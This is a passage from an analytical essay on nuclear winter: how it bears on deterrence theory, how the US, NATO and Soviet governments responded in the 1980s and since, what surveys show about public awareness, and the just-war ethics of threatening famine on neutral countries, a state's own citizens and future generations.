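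This last point is weaker evidence than it seems. By Scouras and colleagues' own reasoning, a government that sincerely feared nuclear winter might leave its forces alone, because it could not remove the danger by itself and would lose by showing its fear. In 2000 Mikhail Gorbachev said that nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act, although little evidence from the 1980s supports him. In The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, American intelligence analysts admitted that they knew what Soviet leaders said in public but not what they privately believed. An American president could not safely have assumed that fear of nuclear winter would stop Soviet leaders from attacking or retaliating.

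### The doomsday machine

One way to stop fear from lowering *p* is to have a machine make the decision. Rueter and Kalil trace the idea of a doomsday machine to Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Kahn, a RAND strategist, imagined a computer wired to sensors and to a device that could destroy all human life. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device. A president's fear couldn't prevent this, so *p* would be 1 and the attacker would lose everything.

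Kahn used the doomsday machine to test what people thought they wanted from a deterrent. The Hudson Institute lists the six qualities he looked for: a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents and controllable. Kahn thought the machine would do very well on the first five, but he rejected it because it was not controllable. Even a deterrent that works well has to be judged by what happens if it fails, and a failure of this one would kill too many people too automatically, with no last chance for anyone to decide otherwise.

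Nuclear winter only partly resembles Kahn's machine. Once enough cities are burning, the smoke rises without anyone's decision, so the harm written as *s* is as inexorable as anything Kahn described. It also costs nothing extra, because governments already own the weapons. But it is much less persuasive. The attacker has to believe a long chain of estimates about fuel, fire and rain, and Los Alamos scientists have disputed an important part of it. Nuclear winter is also as prone to accidents as the arsenals are, because a war started by a false alarm burns the same cities as a deliberate one.

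Retaliation still requires a human order, and fear of nuclear winter makes it harder to believe that a leader would give one. A letter to The New York Review of Books replying to the writer Theodore Draper attacks supporters of mutual assured destruction who proposed automating this step, as in Kahn's machine, by launching American missiles on electronic signs of an attack. They hoped to make a suicidal threat look sincere. The letter argues that a ruinous bluff weakens the belief that the United States would respond at all, while an automatic launch raises the chance of starting a war by mistake. Nuclear winter strengthens both objections, because it makes the bluff harder to believe and means that a mistaken launch would destroy the country's own harvests even if the other side never fired back.

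### Leaving something to chance

Thomas Schelling argues that such a threat can deter without a machine to carry it out. A president may be unable to threaten nuclear suicide convincingly, but can take steps that might lead to it. In a passage that Sharon Weiner quotes, Schelling describes this threat as "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." Sending troops into a contested area, putting bombers on alert or firing a single warhead at an airfield would raise the risk that events get out of control. A leader who would never choose a general war might accept a 10 percent risk of one, so the threat to run that risk is believable.

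If both sides would suffer equally, nuclear winter gives neither an advantage in this kind of contest. It makes general war worse, so a smaller risk of war is enough to deter. To outweigh a Soviet gain of 30, NATO would have to create a risk above 30 percent if each side would lose 100 in a general war, but only above 15 percent if each would lose 200. NATO runs the same risk, however, and its expected loss at the break-even point is 30 in both cases. The side that cares more about the outcome, or is more willing to gamble, still has the better chance of winning.

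The calculation depends on leaders knowing roughly how much risk they are creating, which they often don't. When President Kennedy and his advisers threatened the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, they did not realize that the nuclear weapons in Cuba were already functional. Sharon Weiner, who gives this example, also cites experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people took very risky gambles to avoid losses. A leader about to lose a war may therefore take risks that would horrify them in peacetime. This tendency makes Schelling's threat more believable, but relying on it is alarming when the losses could include most of the world's food.

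Fear of nuclear winter may also reduce the chance of losing control. The General Accounting Office thought it could encourage better safeguards, and listed measures that Congress had asked the executive branch to study, including coded locks on submarine missiles, more robust communication lines between nuclear-armed governments, and better training for the officials who would handle an alert. Each measure makes an unintended war less likely, and so removes a little of the uncertainty that Schelling's threat relies on. Governments should still adopt them, because an accident can happen on any day, while that uncertainty helps in bargaining only during a crisis.

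In the Cold War, an attacker held back because nobody could be sure that the victim would show restraint. Gertler feared that nuclear winter would "swing the preponderance of doubt" the other way, so that an attacker might doubt that the victim would retaliate. That doubt seems unlikely to be strong enough to lead to an attack on American cities, since in the example above the attacker would need to be more than 85 percent sure of restraint. Gertler's fear is much more plausible for an attack on an ally, when the president's advisers would have time to warn of the damage to American wheat crops.

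### Whether the existing horrors are enough

Many strategists thought that nuclear winter changed nothing, because nuclear war was already terrible enough. An essay in The New York Review of Books traces this view to Bernard Brodie, one of the first American nuclear strategists. Brodie thought the bomb was useful only for making war between nuclear powers irrational and suicidal. If such a war was already suicidal, nuclear winter could add little to deterrence. As Secretary of Defense, Weinberger gave Congress a similar answer in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985).

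Scouras and colleagues reply that it matters greatly whether hundreds of millions of people die or billions, especially because many of the additional deaths would be in countries that took no part in the war. This is plainly right morally but less certain as a claim about deterrence, and they concede that planners who think nuclear winter should make no difference to deterrence make that true by believing it.

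The formula supports the strategists on one point. Suppose *L* is 1,000 instead of 100, as it might be for a superpower that expected to lose a third of its people. Then *p* has to exceed 3 percent to outweigh a gain of 30. If nuclear winter adds another 1,000, *p* has to exceed 1.5 percent. No government can estimate the chance of retaliation that precisely, so the extra harm adds little deterrence against an all-out attack on a well-armed enemy.

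The same reasoning also counts against the pessimists. If an American president already expected retaliation to bring a second Soviet attack that would destroy what was left of the country, losing the next few harvests would add little reason not to fire. Whatever kept *p* above 3 percent before 1983, whether anger, confusion or a sense of duty, would probably have kept it there afterwards. In the central case, the horrors of ordinary nuclear war therefore limit both effects of nuclear winter, which weakens Gertler's warning as well as the claim that nuclear winter strengthens deterrence.

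*s* still matters, because the horrors Brodie had in mind reach an attacker only if the enemy can and will strike back. A government that thought it could disarm its enemy, or that faced one with no nuclear weapons, would have little reason to fear them. The only large harm left would then come from the smoke of its own attack, and would depend on how many cities the attack burned.

Because Indian and Pakistani farms would suffer much less from the cold than northern ones, fear of nuclear winter would do less to deter India and Pakistan from attacking or retaliating than it would the United States or Russia. Most of the climatic harm would fall on other countries. Gertler expected this to make American foreign policy more interventionist, since the United States would want to secure and even enforce peace among other countries capable of nuclear war. Scouras and colleagues agree that every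 government worried about nuclear winter would have a great interest in preventing such regional wars. But an attacker will not take outsiders' losses into account unless they give it a reason to, through aid, sanctions or threats of their own.

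## Did governments and the public change their minds?

By early 1985, senior officials in both Washington and Moscow had heard of nuclear winter. There is no known record of either government changing a war plan because of it.

### The Pentagon's answer

In 1984 Congress ordered the US Defense Department to explain what nuclear winter meant for strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defence. Weinberger replied in March 1985 with a 17-page report, about half of it on the science. He accepted that smoke and dust could cool the Earth but thought nobody could say by how much. A Pentagon advisory panel had told him that the evidence allowed for either months of freezing temperatures or no long-term effect.

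His most specific evidence came from the researchers Small and Bush, who had estimated the smoke from fires around 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities. Their total was smaller than the comparable TTAPS figure by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. This is a serious criticism of the TTAPS estimate for wildfires, but in the baseline war the smoke from cities alone was enough to pass Sagan's threshold.

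Weinberger concluded that the finding "only strengthen[ed] the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war. He thought the United States was already doing this through deterrence, arms negotiations and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. He pointed out that over about 20 years the United States had cut the number of its nuclear weapons by some 30 percent and their total explosive power by nearly three-quarters. The area those weapons could destroy had fallen by roughly two-thirds, less than their explosive power, because several small explosions flatten more ground than one large one of the same total power. The reduction began long before anyone worried about smoke, and greater accuracy explains much of it.

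Some people had suggested that the United States could relax a little, since fear of the effects on the climate would restrain the Soviet Union. Weinberger disagreed, because he could not be confident that Soviet leaders expected severe effects from every attack the United States needed to deter. He was probably right, given how little soot a strike on missile silos might produce. He was less convincing when he complained that studies of burning cities misrepresented American strategy, which he said did not target civilians. The General Accounting Office noted that this left open how many military targets inside cities the United States would hit.

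The report annoyed some members of Congress, and Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, called it "mostly mush", according to Malhotra and Jaworek. Congress demanded a second report, which appeared in March 1986. It drew on the physicist Edward Teller, a leading critic of the TTAPS work, and again recommended the missile shield and newer weapons. Malhotra and Jaworek complain that the Pentagon treated scientific uncertainty as a reason to leave policy alone, when it should have prompted more research. This is slightly unfair to Weinberger, who did support a research programme. But the government spent only $5.5 million on it in 1986, although the scientists who drafted the plan had offered a $14 million option.

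The General Accounting Office published its own review in the same month. Its staff interviewed officials across the Defense Department and the armed services, who all knew about nuclear winter but had no plans to act on it. One official on the planning staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, explained that target planners counted only immediate blast damage, as planners had in 1960. A White House science official thought any assessment of policy was four or five years away. The White House science office objected that the review gave the theory too much credit by discussing its policy implications at all.

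Some people in the government were willing to think about the subject. Gertler had already set out the danger to NATO. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* describes another study, which questioned American civil defence and the choice of targets but did not represent official policy. Reagan seems to have taken the idea more seriously than his Defense Department did. In a newspaper interview in February 1985, he recalled a 19th-century summer ruined by a volcano and wondered what a whole nuclear war would do. According to the National Security Archive, he called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", and in a 1988 study several government agencies expected severe disruption of food production.

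### How NATO kept its distance

Nuclear winter was a bigger problem for NATO than for the Pentagon, because NATO relied on a threat to use nuclear weapons first. *The Frosty Diplomacy of Nuclear Winter* (Turchetti, 2022) describes how NATO officials avoided commenting on the finding while supporting research that made the environmental effects of nuclear war look milder. Paul Crutzen, whose work on smoke had started the subject, wanted to bring nuclear winter into NATO's science programme. The physicist Robert Chabbal secretly blocked him because he worried about how the research would affect the alliance's nuclear policy.

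Pentagon representatives briefed NATO on nuclear winter in March 1985. The alliance said nothing about it in public until 1986, when its secretary general, Lord Carrington, discussed it in a speech. By then, Turchetti writes, the Pentagon had endorsed the sceptical conclusions of an annual seminar at Erice in Sicily, where Teller was a prominent speaker. NATO removed nuclear winter from the studies it sponsored.

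However, Erice was also open to scientists who were not sceptics. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov presented the Soviet simulations there in both 1983 and 1984. NATO could not stop the research, which went on in universities and government laboratories in several countries, but it could avoid paying for evidence that its member governments would then have had to answer. Its behaviour suggests that officials thought the public might believe the finding, but is a poor guide to whether the finding was true.

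### The same finding, different lessons

Rueter and Kalil called the American debate theological because hawks and doves each argued that nuclear winter supported largely the policies they already favoured.

A hawkish article in Reason argued that a freeze on new weapons would be the worst possible response to the threat of nuclear winter, because it would preserve the older Soviet warheads, which were most likely to cause severe climatic effects. Weinberger made much the same argument.

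Both sides could rationally become more confident. If a nuclear war would be worse than anyone thought, people have a stronger reason to want whatever they believe prevents one, whether missile defence or disarmament. What each side failed to concede is clearer evidence of bias. Weinberger did not mention that a missile shield would do nothing about the smoke from American strikes. Sagan did better by conceding the point about burrowing warheads, even though it weakened his argument.

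The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. Brian Martin observed in 1988 that the TTAPS group and the biologists thought it enough to show that the worst effects might happen, while their critics wanted to know what was most likely. Both can be reasonable questions, but they lead to different policies from the same evidence. A government deciding whether to buy insurance asks whether the worst might happen, whereas Weinberger, who was deciding whether to change a war plan, asked something closer to what was most likely.

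Rueter and Kalil preferred a third group, the "pragmatic Center," which they credited with a more flexible and subtle understanding of the nuclear dilemma. Joseph Nye, whose writing on nuclear winter they cite, belonged to a Harvard group that added owls, who worried mainly about accidents and loss of control, to the usual hawks and doves. For an owl, nuclear winter is a reason to improve communications and safeguards, which make sense whether the smoke would cause a severe winter or only a bad harvest. Other analysts treated lasting scientific uncertainty as a possible outcome to plan for. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball thought it the most likely outcome, and the uncertainty has lasted so far.

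Hardly anyone in power followed any of this advice. Rueter and Kalil note that the Pentagon was still seeking large warheads and planning to attack cities. Several well-known books on nuclear strategy published by 1990 did not discuss nuclear winter, and neither did Weinberger's memoir of his years at the Pentagon.

### What Moscow made of it

The CIA's secret interagency assessment *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) makes the fullest American case that Moscow publicly accepted the theory of nuclear winter mainly for propaganda.

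Much of the suspicion centred on Aleksandrov, a mathematician and computer specialist whose superiors had moved him into climate research. From 1978 he made several visits to the United States, where he used a Cray-1 supercomputer at the National Center for Atmospheric Research and obtained two versions of an American climate model. In 1983 Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, probably directed him to study nuclear winter. Aleksandrov heard the basic numbers at the TTAPS group's review meeting in April and had a printed report in English by August, which the CIA considered highly unusual speed for Soviet science. He ran a simplified model on a Soviet computer that needed many hours for a calculation the Cray could do in about eight minutes.

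The CIA credited the Soviet group with two modest advances: the three-dimensional model and, in 1984, the simulation of smoke that moved with the winds. Otherwise the work relied on American ideas, data and models. Soviet scientists admitted errors in private that they left out of their public statements. The analysts believed the main Soviet aim was to persuade Western scientists, and through them Western voters, that the American arsenal was too large. They also suspected that the exchanges gave the Soviet Union useful access to American computing.

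This is a good case that the Soviet government used the research as propaganda, but it doesn't show that the results were wrong. Weinberger was right that the Soviet work could not independently confirm the TTAPS study, but neither could the early American simulations that used the same smoke estimates.

On March 31, 1985, Aleksandrov gave a talk on nuclear winter in Córdoba, Spain, then set off for the Soviet embassy in Madrid and vanished, so he could no longer answer his critics. The journalist Andrew Revkin, quoted by the Pulitzer Center, thinks Aleksandrov is almost certainly dead. Nobody has established what happened to him or why.

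The CIA expected no change in Soviet weapons or plans. Soviet strategy called for massive early strikes, and Soviet planners doubted that a small nuclear war would stay small, so keeping a war small to limit smoke conflicted with how they meant to fight. The analysts thought that Soviet officials would therefore demand a standard of proof that scientists probably could not meet. They also noted that Soviet leaders could see no response to nuclear winter in American weapons programmes. Three months later, Weinberger told Congress that he could see no response in Soviet policy, so each government could cite the other's inaction to justify its own.

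A joint study with the Soviet Union might have helped. In a non-binding resolution attached to a 1985 law, Congress urged Reagan to propose one, but the CIA had already predicted that the Soviets would refuse because they publicly maintained that the matter was settled.

### Did nuclear winter reduce the arsenals?

Robock, Xia and colleagues claim in the title of their 2023 article that fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world. The best evidence for this is Mikhail Gorbachev's remark that knowing about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He said this in a 2000 Salon interview, *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia*, when asked about his bold steps to reverse the arms race. He credited models by Russian and American scientists.

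Gorbachev very probably knew about the research at the time. Velikhov, its main promoter in Moscow, reportedly said that he had briefed the foreign and defence ministers himself before Gorbachev took power in March 1985. The American physicist Frank von Hippel had been discussing disarmament with senior Soviet scientists without knowing how influential they were. He recalls in an interview (Kurokawa and von Hippel 2021, *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3*) learning that two of them, Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, were advising the new leader. Revkin says in an interview with The World that Gorbachev embraced the idea of nuclear winter.

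But the statement came some 15 years after the event, at a forum where Gorbachev was campaigning for the environment, and he immediately drew a lesson about pollution from it. At other times he stressed other causes. *Turning Point at Chernobyl* (Gorbachev, 2006) presents the 1986 reactor accident as the event that revealed how horrifying nuclear devastation would be. The historian Vladislav Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, agrees that the threat of nuclear disaster was an important stimulus for the new Soviet leaders, and adds that the worldwide antinuclear movement also influenced them. Nuclear winter was part of that threat and gave the movement one of its arguments, so its influence is difficult to separate from theirs.

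The treaties show little sign that nuclear winter changed governments' minds. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, but Reagan had proposed eliminating the longer-range ones in 1981, two years before the TTAPS study. The START treaty of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules, three times the upper end of Sagan's threshold. Negotiators who wanted to prevent a nuclear winter would have aimed far lower, or tried to limit attacks on cities. The CIA had suggested that a large increase in Soviet food reserves for civil defence might be an early sign that the leadership was taking the danger seriously, but nobody seems to have reported such an increase.

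Other explanations account for the cuts better. More accurate missiles had let the United States manage with less explosive power since the 1960s. The deepest reductions came after the Soviet Union collapsed, when politicians had largely stopped talking about nuclear winter. In 1986 the General Accounting Office found little evidence that nuclear winter had helped restart arms talks. The prospect of nuclear winter may well have strengthened Gorbachev's conviction that a nuclear war could not be won, and so made him readier to accept cuts that others had proposed, but the evidence does not tie any particular reduction to it.

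### What the public knows now

Most people have since forgotten about nuclear winter or never heard of it. For *Public Awareness of Nuclear Winter and Implications for Escalation Control* (2023), Paul Ingram of the University of Cambridge surveyed 3,000 people online, half in Britain and half in the United States. Only 3.2 percent of the British and 7.5 percent of the Americans said they knew much about nuclear winter from recent media or culture. Slightly more remembered it from the 1980s.

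Ingram also ran an experiment in which half the people in each country saw infographics about the climate and famine that might follow a nuclear war, based on the study by Xia and colleagues. Everyone then read fictional news reports, set a few months in the future, in which Russia used a nuclear weapon against Ukraine, and said how the West should respond. Support for nuclear retaliation was 16 percent lower among Americans who had seen the infographics than among those who had not, and 13 percent lower among the British.

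These differences are proportional. Only about a fifth of people favoured nuclear retaliation in the first place, so a 16 percent drop means about 15 people in 100 instead of 18. With some 750 people in each group, a gap that small could arise by chance in one country, but finding it in both makes it more believable. Ingram reported larger drops, of about a third, among British Conservatives and American Democrats, whose parties were then in power. Those groups were smaller, so their results are less certain.

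People answered within minutes of seeing the pictures, and they were asked about a hypothetical war in a country that neither Britain nor the United States had promised to defend. The result fits Gertler's worry that knowledge of nuclear winter would weaken support for using nuclear weapons on another country's behalf. It is much weaker evidence of what a president would do. It may be more striking that few people supported nuclear retaliation even when they had not been told about famine.

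### Official policy up to 2026

Malhotra and Jaworek reviewed the official record in 2023 and found that the prospect of nuclear winter had no evident effect on how any government plans to use its nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 lists achieving American objectives "if deterrence fails" among the purposes of nuclear weapons, but does not address how worldwide climatic effects would change the chance of achieving them. That year's US National Security Strategy called climate change the existential challenge of our time.

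In January 2022, China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They acknowledged that using nuclear weapons would have far-reaching consequences but did not mention the climate. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024, which sets out when Russia might use nuclear weapons, also does not mention how smoke from a nuclear war would affect Russian harvests.

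Countries without nuclear weapons have shown more interest. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, which concluded that no state or international body could cope with the emergency. The conferences led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021. Nuclear-armed states stayed away from most of the meetings, and none has joined the treaty.

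The nuclear-armed states' votes on the United Nations panel in 2024 partly matched their policies on first use. China, which voted for the panel, promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so it has less to fear from evidence that a first strike would harm the attacker. Britain, France and Russia voted against it. Britain and France keep the option of using nuclear weapons first, and Russia has repeatedly hinted at using them over Ukraine.

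The United States has been more willing to commission research than to act on it. Congress ordered the National Academies' 2025 review, much as it had ordered Weinberger's report 40 years earlier, but no federal research programme has followed.

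## Is it wrong to threaten a catastrophe that would reach neutral countries and one's own people?

Most victims of a nuclear winter would live in countries that had taken no part in the war. In the largest war that Xia's team modelled, 5.3 billion people were left without food. Earlier moral arguments about deterrence mostly concerned Soviet civilians, whom Western governments threatened to restrain their rulers. The smoke would also reach people in countries such as Brazil and Nigeria, whose governments nobody was trying to restrain, and the threatening country's own citizens.

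### Discrimination, proportionality and double effect

Just war thinking is a tradition, going back to Augustine in the fifth century, about when a country may fight and what it may do in a war. McMahan (1985) sets out two of its rules in *Deterrence and Deontology*. Discrimination forbids the intentional killing of non-combatants. Proportionality requires the expected good of an attack to outweigh its expected harm. The doctrine of double effect connects the two rules by permitting an act with a harmful side effect if the act is otherwise acceptable, the harm is neither the aim nor a means to it, and the good is large enough to justify the harm.

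If a US attack on Russian silos, airfields and headquarters started 150 separate city fires, about 5 Tg of soot would reach the stratosphere, assuming each fire contributed as much as in the largest war Xia's team modelled. By the team's estimates, that could leave some 255 million people without food if trade stopped, most of them probably in countries at peace.

The principle of discrimination gives these people little protection. One common test of intention, which McMahan describes, is whether the attackers would have achieved their aims just as well if the victims had been elsewhere. An American general who destroyed a Russian airfield would achieve his aim just as well if rain washed out the smoke and no one in Nigeria starved, so by this test the famine is a side effect. *The Church and the Bomb*, a 1982 British church study that McMahan quotes, takes a stricter view and treats predictable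 civilian deaths as part of what one aims at in choosing a weapon that causes them. No test of intention is generally accepted.

Proportionality is much harder to satisfy. It can require comparisons nobody knows how to make, such as weighing some people's lives against other people's liberty, but here there could be lives on both sides. A president might claim that the strike would prevent an all-out war that would leave 5.3 billion people without food. Leaving aside deaths from the explosions, a strike that starved 255 million would then be proportionate if it lowered the chance of that war by about five percentage points. A frightened government could easily persuade itself that a strike would do this. But attacking Russia's missiles seems far more likely to start an all-out war than to prevent one. McMahan thinks that virtually every use of nuclear weapons that strategists consider realistic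 would break one rule or the other, in many cases because of the risk of escalation.

This is why "we do not aim at civilians" is a weaker justification than it was. It only ever addressed the principle of discrimination. As long as the unintended deaths were close to the targets, planners could also claim to reduce them with smaller and more accurate warheads. They can't predict where a famine will strike, and in 1986 they were still counting only immediate blast damage.

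The American government has since made this omission harder to defend. During the Cold War it held that the rules in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions did not apply to nuclear weapons. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan (not the astronomer Carl Sagan) writes in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* that the Obama administration announced that all nuclear plans must respect the principles of discrimination and proportionality. Vega (2023) argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that any judgement of proportionality that leaves out the climate is incomplete. A government that accepts the proportionality rule therefore needs to estimate how much smoke its nuclear attacks would produce.

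A government can also lose the defence of double effect by relying on the side effect. Scott Sagan had proposed using nuclear weapons only where conventional ones would fail, and at the lowest possible yield. A critic told him privately that less collateral damage would mean weaker deterrence. Sagan replied that damage a government wants for deterrence is not collateral. The same reply applies to anyone who welcomes nuclear winter because it makes the threat more frightening. If planners kept targets in Russian cities partly so that Russian leaders would fear a famine, hunger in Russia would be a means of deterrence. Hunger in Nigeria would still be a side effect, because it would not frighten Russian leaders.

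### What is owed to countries at peace

People may usually harm an attacker in self-defence, but harming bystanders is much harder to justify. Rohlfing, in *The Myth of "Just" Nuclear Deterrence*, asks whether a country may save itself if doing so could also bring down neutral states. She thinks self-defence cannot justify a response whose effects are out of proportion to its military aims.

Neutral countries also have less to gain from deterrence. McMahan (1986) suggested in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* that many of the world's people might live no worse under Soviet domination than they already did. He asked whether one would rather be a dissident in 1980s Poland or in Iran under the Shah. A farmer in a poor neutral country had little at stake in the superpowers' contest but could lose several harvests if they fought.

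Defenders can answer that this farmer also benefits from peace among the great powers, and that if deterrence prevents a nuclear war, the smoke never reaches her fields. This is a fair answer if deterrence does make nuclear war less likely. It works better for a few weapons than for thousands, because the thousandth warhead probably adds very little to the peace that neutral countries enjoy but could still burn another city. Rendall (2021), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that third parties would suffer most of the damage from a major nuclear war, and that this makes continued reliance on large arsenals indefensible.

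The problem is worst for retaliation, because smoke from the first strike would already be spreading over neutral countries. If that strike had lifted 16 Tg of soot and retaliation added another 10, hundreds of millions more people could go without food, judging by Xia's estimates. Vega does not think this rules out retaliation, but wants leaders to weigh an immediate, decisive reply against the food it would destroy. Vega accepts that this might weaken the threat of retaliation. But an accident or mistake would also do far more harm if it could cause a famine, and Vega concludes that deterrence may then be an unsuitable way to limit the danger.

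Vega also infers a "soft cap" on the number of high-yield warheads that countries can explode before they cause a global famine, and argues that this weakens the case for nuclear superiority. The argument about superiority is sound, but the cap is less convincing because Xia's estimates rise steadily from the smallest war. There is no number of burning cities below which a planner could ignore the harm to countries at peace.

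### Kavka's paradox

Kenny's argument about wrongful intentions assumes that it is always wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, argued that this principle fails in certain situations. The defender must reasonably and correctly believe four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the attack comes.
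2. This intention would very probably prevent the attack.
3. The threatened harm is very large, but no greater than roughly the harm of the attack.
4. If the attack came anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Under the fourth condition, retaliation would be wrong. Yet if the defender forms the intention to retaliate, the attack will probably never come and nobody will die. Kavka assumed that when a disaster involving serious injustice is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected result, provided the risk of doing something inherently evil is small. On this assumption, the defender should form the intention. An intention normally matters because it leads to the act, but one meant to deter also has its own effects on other people, and if it succeeds, there is no attack to retaliate against.

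Two further paradoxes follow. A rational and morally good leader could not sincerely form the intention, because the leader would know of conclusive reasons not to act on it. So it might be right for such a leader to try to become a worse person who cared more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka admitted that bluffing would usually be a better plan, so cases that require a real intention are rare. But he noted that many strategists believed nuclear bluffs would fail.

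Kavka therefore thought Kenny's argument against deterrence was inconclusive at best. The philosopher David Lewis sided with Kavka, though he noted in *Devil's Bargains* that forming the intention might still be wrong for other reasons, such as being too risky.

McMahan opposed deterrence but also rejected the argument from intentions. He imagined two small nuclear powers under threat. The leaders of Sinceria fully intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia, for moral reasons, have deliberately not decided whether to. Incertia's enemies sense the hesitation, so Incertia is more likely to be attacked and, on balance, more likely to use its weapons. By the argument from intentions, only Sinceria acts wrongly, which McMahan found absurd. He thought the real objection was to the risk. Citizens who support deterrence accept a chance that their government will murder millions of people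 in their name. This objection is not absolute, because it depends on the size of the risk and on the alternatives. Unlike the argument from intentions, it becomes stronger when the possible victims include most of the world.

### Does the paradox survive nuclear winter?

Kavka's example already included deaths in other countries and perhaps enough fallout to destroy humanity. Nuclear winter is a more plausible way for retaliation to cause worldwide harm. It also strengthens his fourth condition, because hunger among the defender's own survivors is another reason not to retaliate.

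The third condition is less secure. Let *a* be the chance of an attack without the threat and *b* the chance with it. Let *O* be the harm of the attack and *R* the harm of retaliation. If retaliation is certain to follow an attack, the threat reduces expected harm only if

*a* × *O* > *b* × (*O* + *R*), or *a*/*b* > 1 + *R*/*O*.

The numbers below are invented, but they show where smoke makes a difference.

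| Attack to be prevented | *O* | *R* | The threat must divide the chance of attack by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of cities, ignoring smoke | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Destruction of cities, counting smoke | 300 | 300 | 2 |
| Invasion of an ally, ignoring smoke | 10 | 100 | 11 |
| Invasion of an ally, counting smoke | 10 | 300 | 31 |

If the enemy's attack would burn cities, smoke adds to the harm on both sides of the comparison and the paradox remains. But a conventional invasion produces almost no soot, so smoke adds only to the harm of the nuclear response. If the invasion would otherwise have a 10 percent chance, the threat would have to cut this to about 0.3 percent. A defender who valued an ally's freedom very highly could raise *O*, but Kavka's argument now supports threats meant to deter nuclear attack much better than it supports the American promise to use nuclear weapons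 first in Europe.

The second paradox also applies to leaders who are not especially good. Kavka thought a vengeful leader could form the intention to retaliate that a moral one could not. But if retaliation would starve the country's own survivors, a leader who cared only about them would have the same difficulty. A version of this problem predates nuclear winter. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes a 1950s doctrine that called full-scale nuclear war suicidal, and hence irrational, but defended threatening it for that very reason. Kavka's example was a small country that deters invasion because it is disposed to resist even when resistance means suicide, though its resistance would not starve its neighbours.

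### Harm to one's own people

Harm to a country's own people makes a nuclear strike morally worse as well as imprudent. Someone who risks only their own life usually wrongs nobody else, but a president whose strike caused famine in Kansas would be killing other people, and their deaths would count for as much as those of Russians or Nigerians. The president would also be betraying citizens' trust, since a government claims its power over them partly in order to protect them. The risk is still less unfair to Americans than to Nigerians, because Americans receive whatever protection the threat provides and can vote against it.

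Their consent is weak, however, and children cannot vote. Sharon Weiner argues that if deterrence depends partly on luck, the citizens of a democracy should knowingly agree to the gamble. She notes that even the president and members of Congress lack full access to the targeting plans. In Ingram's survey, few Americans said they knew much about nuclear winter.

Governments impose some risks without individual consent, as when they build roads or conscript soldiers, so the lack of consent does not settle the question. But the comparison with soldiers is weaker than it looks because, as McMahan points out, someone may be willing to die for a country only on the assumption that it will survive. That willingness does not imply that everyone is willing to risk everyone's life. He adds that a person who would rather die than live under Soviet rule could still make that choice under Soviet rule,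 while a nuclear war would give no choice to the many who would rather live.

Agreeing to the threat is also different from agreeing to carry it out. A voter might support a threat that made attack unlikely but, after surviving an attack, strongly oppose retaliation because it would put more smoke over the remaining American farmland. The government would have only the survivors left to protect, and retaliation would harm them.

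The prospect of nuclear winter makes prudence and morality coincide more often. Joseph Nye recalls a French diplomat who told him that ethics was too vague for international affairs, so he considered only the interests of France. Even that diplomat would have reason not to burn a hundred Russian cities if French wheat would fail as a result. There are also both prudential and moral reasons not to retaliate if doing so would deepen a famine at home.

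Prudence and morality give different answers when most of the harm falls on other people. Pearce and Denkenberger's limit of 100 weapons would spare Americans from starvation, but it would still allow an attack that killed 34 million people in China, one of the worst massacres in history. Prudence also depends on whose interests the leader is considering. Rhys Lewis-Jones, writing in The Loop, argues that what governments call survival is really the survival of the regime. Scott Sagan similarly argues that dictators may not care much about their own civilians but probably do care about their armies, their power and their lives. A ruler who expected to survive in a well-stocked bunker might not regard a national famine as self-harm.

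### Extinction and people not yet born

Carl Sagan thought the full stakes of a nuclear war included the people who would never be born if humanity died out, as well as the people killed. If about 5 billion people live in each century, and humanity lasts the ten million years typical of a successful species, some 500 trillion people are still to come. He concluded that extinction would be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. By the same arithmetic, a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 5 billion people.

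Jonathan Schell and the philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar view without the multiplication. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell imagined a substance that sterilised everyone but did no other harm. Nobody would die sooner, but humanity would end, and Schell called this a second death, distinct from the deaths of individuals. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the war that kills everyone would end human history, which might have barely begun.

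An obvious difficulty is that people who never exist lose nothing. McMahan replies that it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be nothing but misery, and that the best explanation is that this would be bad for that person. If so, creating someone with a good life must benefit that person, and there is some moral reason to provide benefits. McMahan uses a point from Parfit to answer the further objection that an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. Large changes in policy alter who meets whom and when they conceive, so eventually entirely different people are born. Suppose a policy makes life slightly better now and considerably worse in two centuries. The people living then would not have existed without the policy, so it is worse for none of them, yet it still seems wrong.

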